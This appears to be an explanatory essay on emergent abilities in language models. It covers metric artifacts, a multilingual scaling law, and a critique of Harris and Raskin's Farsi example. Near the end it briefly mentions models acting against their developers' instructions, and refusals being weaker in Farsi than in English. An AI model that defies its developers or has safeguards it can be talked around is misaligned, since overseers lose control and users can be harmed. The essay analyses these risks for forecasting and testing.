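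Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers is one example. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while versions of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. The size at which an ability appears in one family of models is therefore a poor predictor of when it will appear in another.

Experts have also misjudged why models fail. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on an English test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design might be responsible and proposed training a different kind of model. The largest version of PaLM later did better than guessing, using the same general design and about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

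Wei and colleagues also sorted the tests in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200, by how scores changed with model size. Scores on a Hindi question-answering test rose smoothly. Scores on the Persian question-answering test from *ParsiNLU* stayed near chance in every earlier model, then jumped in PaLM. On a test of Persian idioms, models beat chance, but larger models did no better than smaller ones. No model beat chance on a test in Kannada.

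Briakou and colleagues counted about six times as many Persian documents as Hindi ones in PaLM's data, so scarcity of text doesn't explain why performance jumped in Persian but not in Hindi. The Persian questions may have been harder. Either way, a forecaster who had seen the Hindi results would not have expected the jump in Persian.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while other metrics show smooth change. For example, a school mathematics problem counts as solved only if the final answer is right.

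Suppose that a problem takes eight steps and that a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It solves the problem with probability

$$p^8$$

Suppose a developer trains five models of increasing size and tests them on 250 such problems. Each model's accuracy per step is ten percentage points higher than that of the previous model.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Chance of solving a problem | Expected number solved |
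|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 3 | 70% | 5.8% | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 16.8% | 42 |
| 5 | 90% | 43.0% | 108 |

The improvement from the first model to the second adds three solved problems, which a tester couldn't distinguish from luck. The same improvement from the fourth to the fifth adds 66. Someone who looked only at final answers would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly in the last two models, but grading each step would show steady progress from the start. (Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may catch its own mistakes, so actual curves won't follow this one exactly.)

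The same effect can make an ability seem to appear suddenly in a second language. If all five models understand 80% of the problems in Bengali, the last one solves about 86 of them and the first still solves about one. The ability to solve math problems would seem to emerge at the same model size in Bengali as in English, even though all five models understood Bengali equally well. This could explain PaLM's results.

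Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress, even though they don't require a model to get several steps right in a row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which a hidden quantity rises smoothly with model size but the test shows only whether it has passed a threshold. For example, the probability a model assigns to the right option might rise from 5% to 30%, but the model still gets no credit if it assigns a higher probability to a wrong option.

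### Jumps that remain on smoother measures

Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. For six of the tests on which LaMDA's scores jumped, they measured the loss, which is low when a model gives the right answer a high probability. The loss improved in small models while their scores stayed flat. But when they rescored three of the tests using measures that give partial credit, the jumps remained. They also could not use the smooth loss curves to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

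*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the objection on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. It used right-or-wrong scoring and two smooth measures, one of which was the probability of the correct answer. On all three measures, models began to improve only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into two clusters, even on a smooth measure. Two training runs of the same size can therefore produce models with different abilities.

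Some jumps therefore come from the scoring and others probably don't. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged some genuine jumps could exist. The debate also matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because a smooth measure helps developers only if they choose it beforehand and know what level of it corresponds to a useful ability. A pupil who asks for help in Bengali needs the right final answer, and the number of pupils a model can help does rise sharply between the fourth and fifth models in the table.

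### Forecasting how languages help each other

Pretraining loss is much easier to predict than test scores. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss for a model of a certain size trained on a certain amount of text. Most such laws cover only English. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one for many languages, using 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For a given language, the predicted loss is

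$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of text in the language, and $E$ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model with unlimited text. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The law accounts for transfer by counting text in other languages towards the effective amount:

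$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_{\text{own}} + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

Each $\tau$ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. The sum covers the three languages that most often appear alongside the target language in the training mixtures, and the last term covers all the others. (The full version also reduces the value of text repeated during training.) Suppose an English token is worth a twentieth of a Swahili token for learning Swahili. A model trained on 1 billion tokens of Swahili and 100 billion of English would then do about as well in Swahili as one trained on 6 billion tokens of Swahili alone.

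Longpre and colleagues tested the law on training runs they hadn't used to fit it. They report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest models, the law scored 0.89, while two earlier laws scored below zero. For new mixtures of languages, it scored 0.82, while the earlier laws scored 0.61 and 0.70. Without the separate values for the three most common companion languages, the law's score for new mixtures fell to 0.66, so knowing which other languages are in the mixture improves the forecast considerably.

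They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others, by comparing models trained on two languages with models trained on one. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Among the 30 languages they show in detail, English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19, more than any other language. Sharing a script helped even more than belonging to the same language family. But whether one language helps another is almost no guide to whether the second helps the first, and Chinese and Farsi are one of the most lopsided pairs.

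The law also predicts how much a model and its training text must grow to cover more languages. To serve four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. This works out to 32% less text per language, because training on one language improves performance in others.

These forecasts are useful, but they predict loss, and a developer can't tell from a predicted loss in Swahili whether the model will solve school problems in Swahili. If abilities do appear below a certain loss, a developer could combine that finding with the forecasts, but it would learn the critical level only after some earlier model had passed it. Using the law also requires knowing how much text the training data contain in each language, which outsiders rarely know. The largest models in the study had 8 billion parameters,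 while PaLM had 540 billion.

### A model that suddenly answered questions in Farsi

The best-known public argument that such surprises point to danger comes from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. They gave a talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, shortly before GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Raskin described models exposed to many languages on the internet, "but then you only train them to answer questions in English". As the models grew, he said, they suddenly began to answer questions in Persian, and "no one knows why".

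Harris still uses the example. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in April, he described a model trained on the internet that was answering questions in English when "suddenly it learns how to answer questions in Farsi", and said no one had taught it the language. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026) summarizes the same interview but refers to models "trained only in English", which Harris didn't say in that passage.

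Raskin named no source, but his source was almost certainly the paper by Wei and colleagues. His previous example was arithmetic in models from the GPT family and from Google, which is shown in the first chart of the figure that includes the Persian test. Soon afterwards, Harris credited Jeff Dean of Google, a co-author of the paper, with a sentence about emergent abilities that appears in it nearly word for word.

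The experiment differs from Raskin's description in two ways. First, nobody had trained the models to answer questions in English. The prompt gave these pretrained models two solved examples and then a new question. Second, size alone didn't produce the ability. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did no better than guessing, but the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability required both a model of that size and PaLM's training data. They suggested that one possible reason for PaLM's better results on such tests was that its training data included more multilingual text.

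PaLM's training data included plenty of Farsi. Briakou and colleagues counted 8.1 million documents or parts of documents written only in Farsi, nearly ten times as many as in Bengali, and another 31,685 that contained translations between Farsi and English. If the Farsi-only texts averaged about 200 to 300 tokens, like texts in languages whose share of the data is known, PaLM trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of Farsi.

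It is also unclear how sudden the change was. Google trained PaLM in only three sizes: 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The ability appeared somewhere between the first two, which differ almost eightfold, and might have grown gradually over that range. The loss measurements that revealed hidden progress on other tests didn't cover the Persian test. So we can say only that a model trained on a large amount of Farsi could answer Farsi questions once it was big enough, and that nobody had predicted how big it would need to be.

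### From surprise to risk

Harris and Raskin use the example as part of a longer argument, which runs roughly as follows:

- Models gain abilities that nobody taught them.
- Nobody can predict these abilities or explain them.
- A model may therefore have other abilities that its developer doesn't know about.
- Some of those may be dangerous, and companies release the models anyway.

In the 2026 interview, Harris goes on to conclude that models behave in unexpected ways "that we aren't able to control".

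In the Farsi example, Google trained PaLM on Farsi text but did not specifically train it to answer questions in Farsi, so it is true only in a narrow sense that nobody taught the model this ability. The example also doesn't show that such abilities are impossible to predict, because the amount of Farsi text and PaLM's results in other languages would have made some skill in Farsi a reasonable guess. It would have been much harder to guess which model size would first pass that particular test.

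The claim about unknown abilities still holds even if those abilities are predictable. A developer can miss an ability it could have predicted because it didn't count the text, write the test or try a second prompt. In their talk, Harris and Raskin say that researchers had only just discovered that GPT models could work out what other people are thinking, about two years after those models came out. This is a better example than Farsi, because a test for Farsi existed and researchers had reported the result within a few months of PaLM's announcement. The test of GPT models may not have measured what it was meant to, but developers evidently release models before anyone has examined everything they can do.

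An unknown ability isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions in Farsi is mostly a benefit, but it becomes a risk if the model's refusals are weaker in Farsi than in English, and tests that miss the skill are likely to miss that weakness too. Wei and colleagues also note that risks in general can grow with model size whether or not they appear suddenly, and they advise researchers to watch for both kinds.

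Harris's conclusion about control doesn't follow from any of this, because a model that answers a Farsi question in Farsi is doing what its user wants. Evidence for the separate problem of models acting against their developers' instructions has to come from cases where they do so. Harris cites some in the same interview, and his argument would be stronger if it rested on them alone.

Whether an ability is unpredictable or merely unexamined also affects what developers should do. If nobody could predict it even with full knowledge of the data, the safest course would be to increase model size in small steps and test after each one. If developers just haven't looked, they can do much of the checking before training, by counting the text in each language, and the rest before release.

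### Whether language is a special case

A critic of Harris could reply that a model's language abilities are weak evidence about its other abilities. A model can answer in Farsi because it trained on Farsi, as anyone who looked at the data would have found. On this view, the ability is no reason to worry that models might develop dangerous abilities with no basis in their training data.

This reply is right that the Persian example isn't evidence that abilities come from nothing. But the training data explain only part of the result. Google trained the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM on the same amount of text as the larger versions, and it didn't pass the Persian test. Size also mattered, as it did for Bengali mathematics.

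The same explanation applies to subjects other than languages. Web text includes chemistry, computer security and accounts of how fraudsters deceive people, so a model learns about those subjects from its training data, just as it learns Farsi. In their talk, Harris and Raskin mention research-level chemistry that people found in ChatGPT after its release. An ability is less mysterious when training data can explain it, but it is no safer, and the developer may still not have known about it.

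Language is special in a more practical way, because developers can list the languages, count the text in each with a program, and give a model the same questions in all of them. Putting MGSM's 250 problems and thirty harmful requests into each of PaLM's 124 languages would produce 34,720 items. A model could answer these cheaply, but finding people to translate and check them would be slow and expensive. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a model might be able to do in chemistry or persuasion, so a developer testing for those abilities can't know when it has finished.
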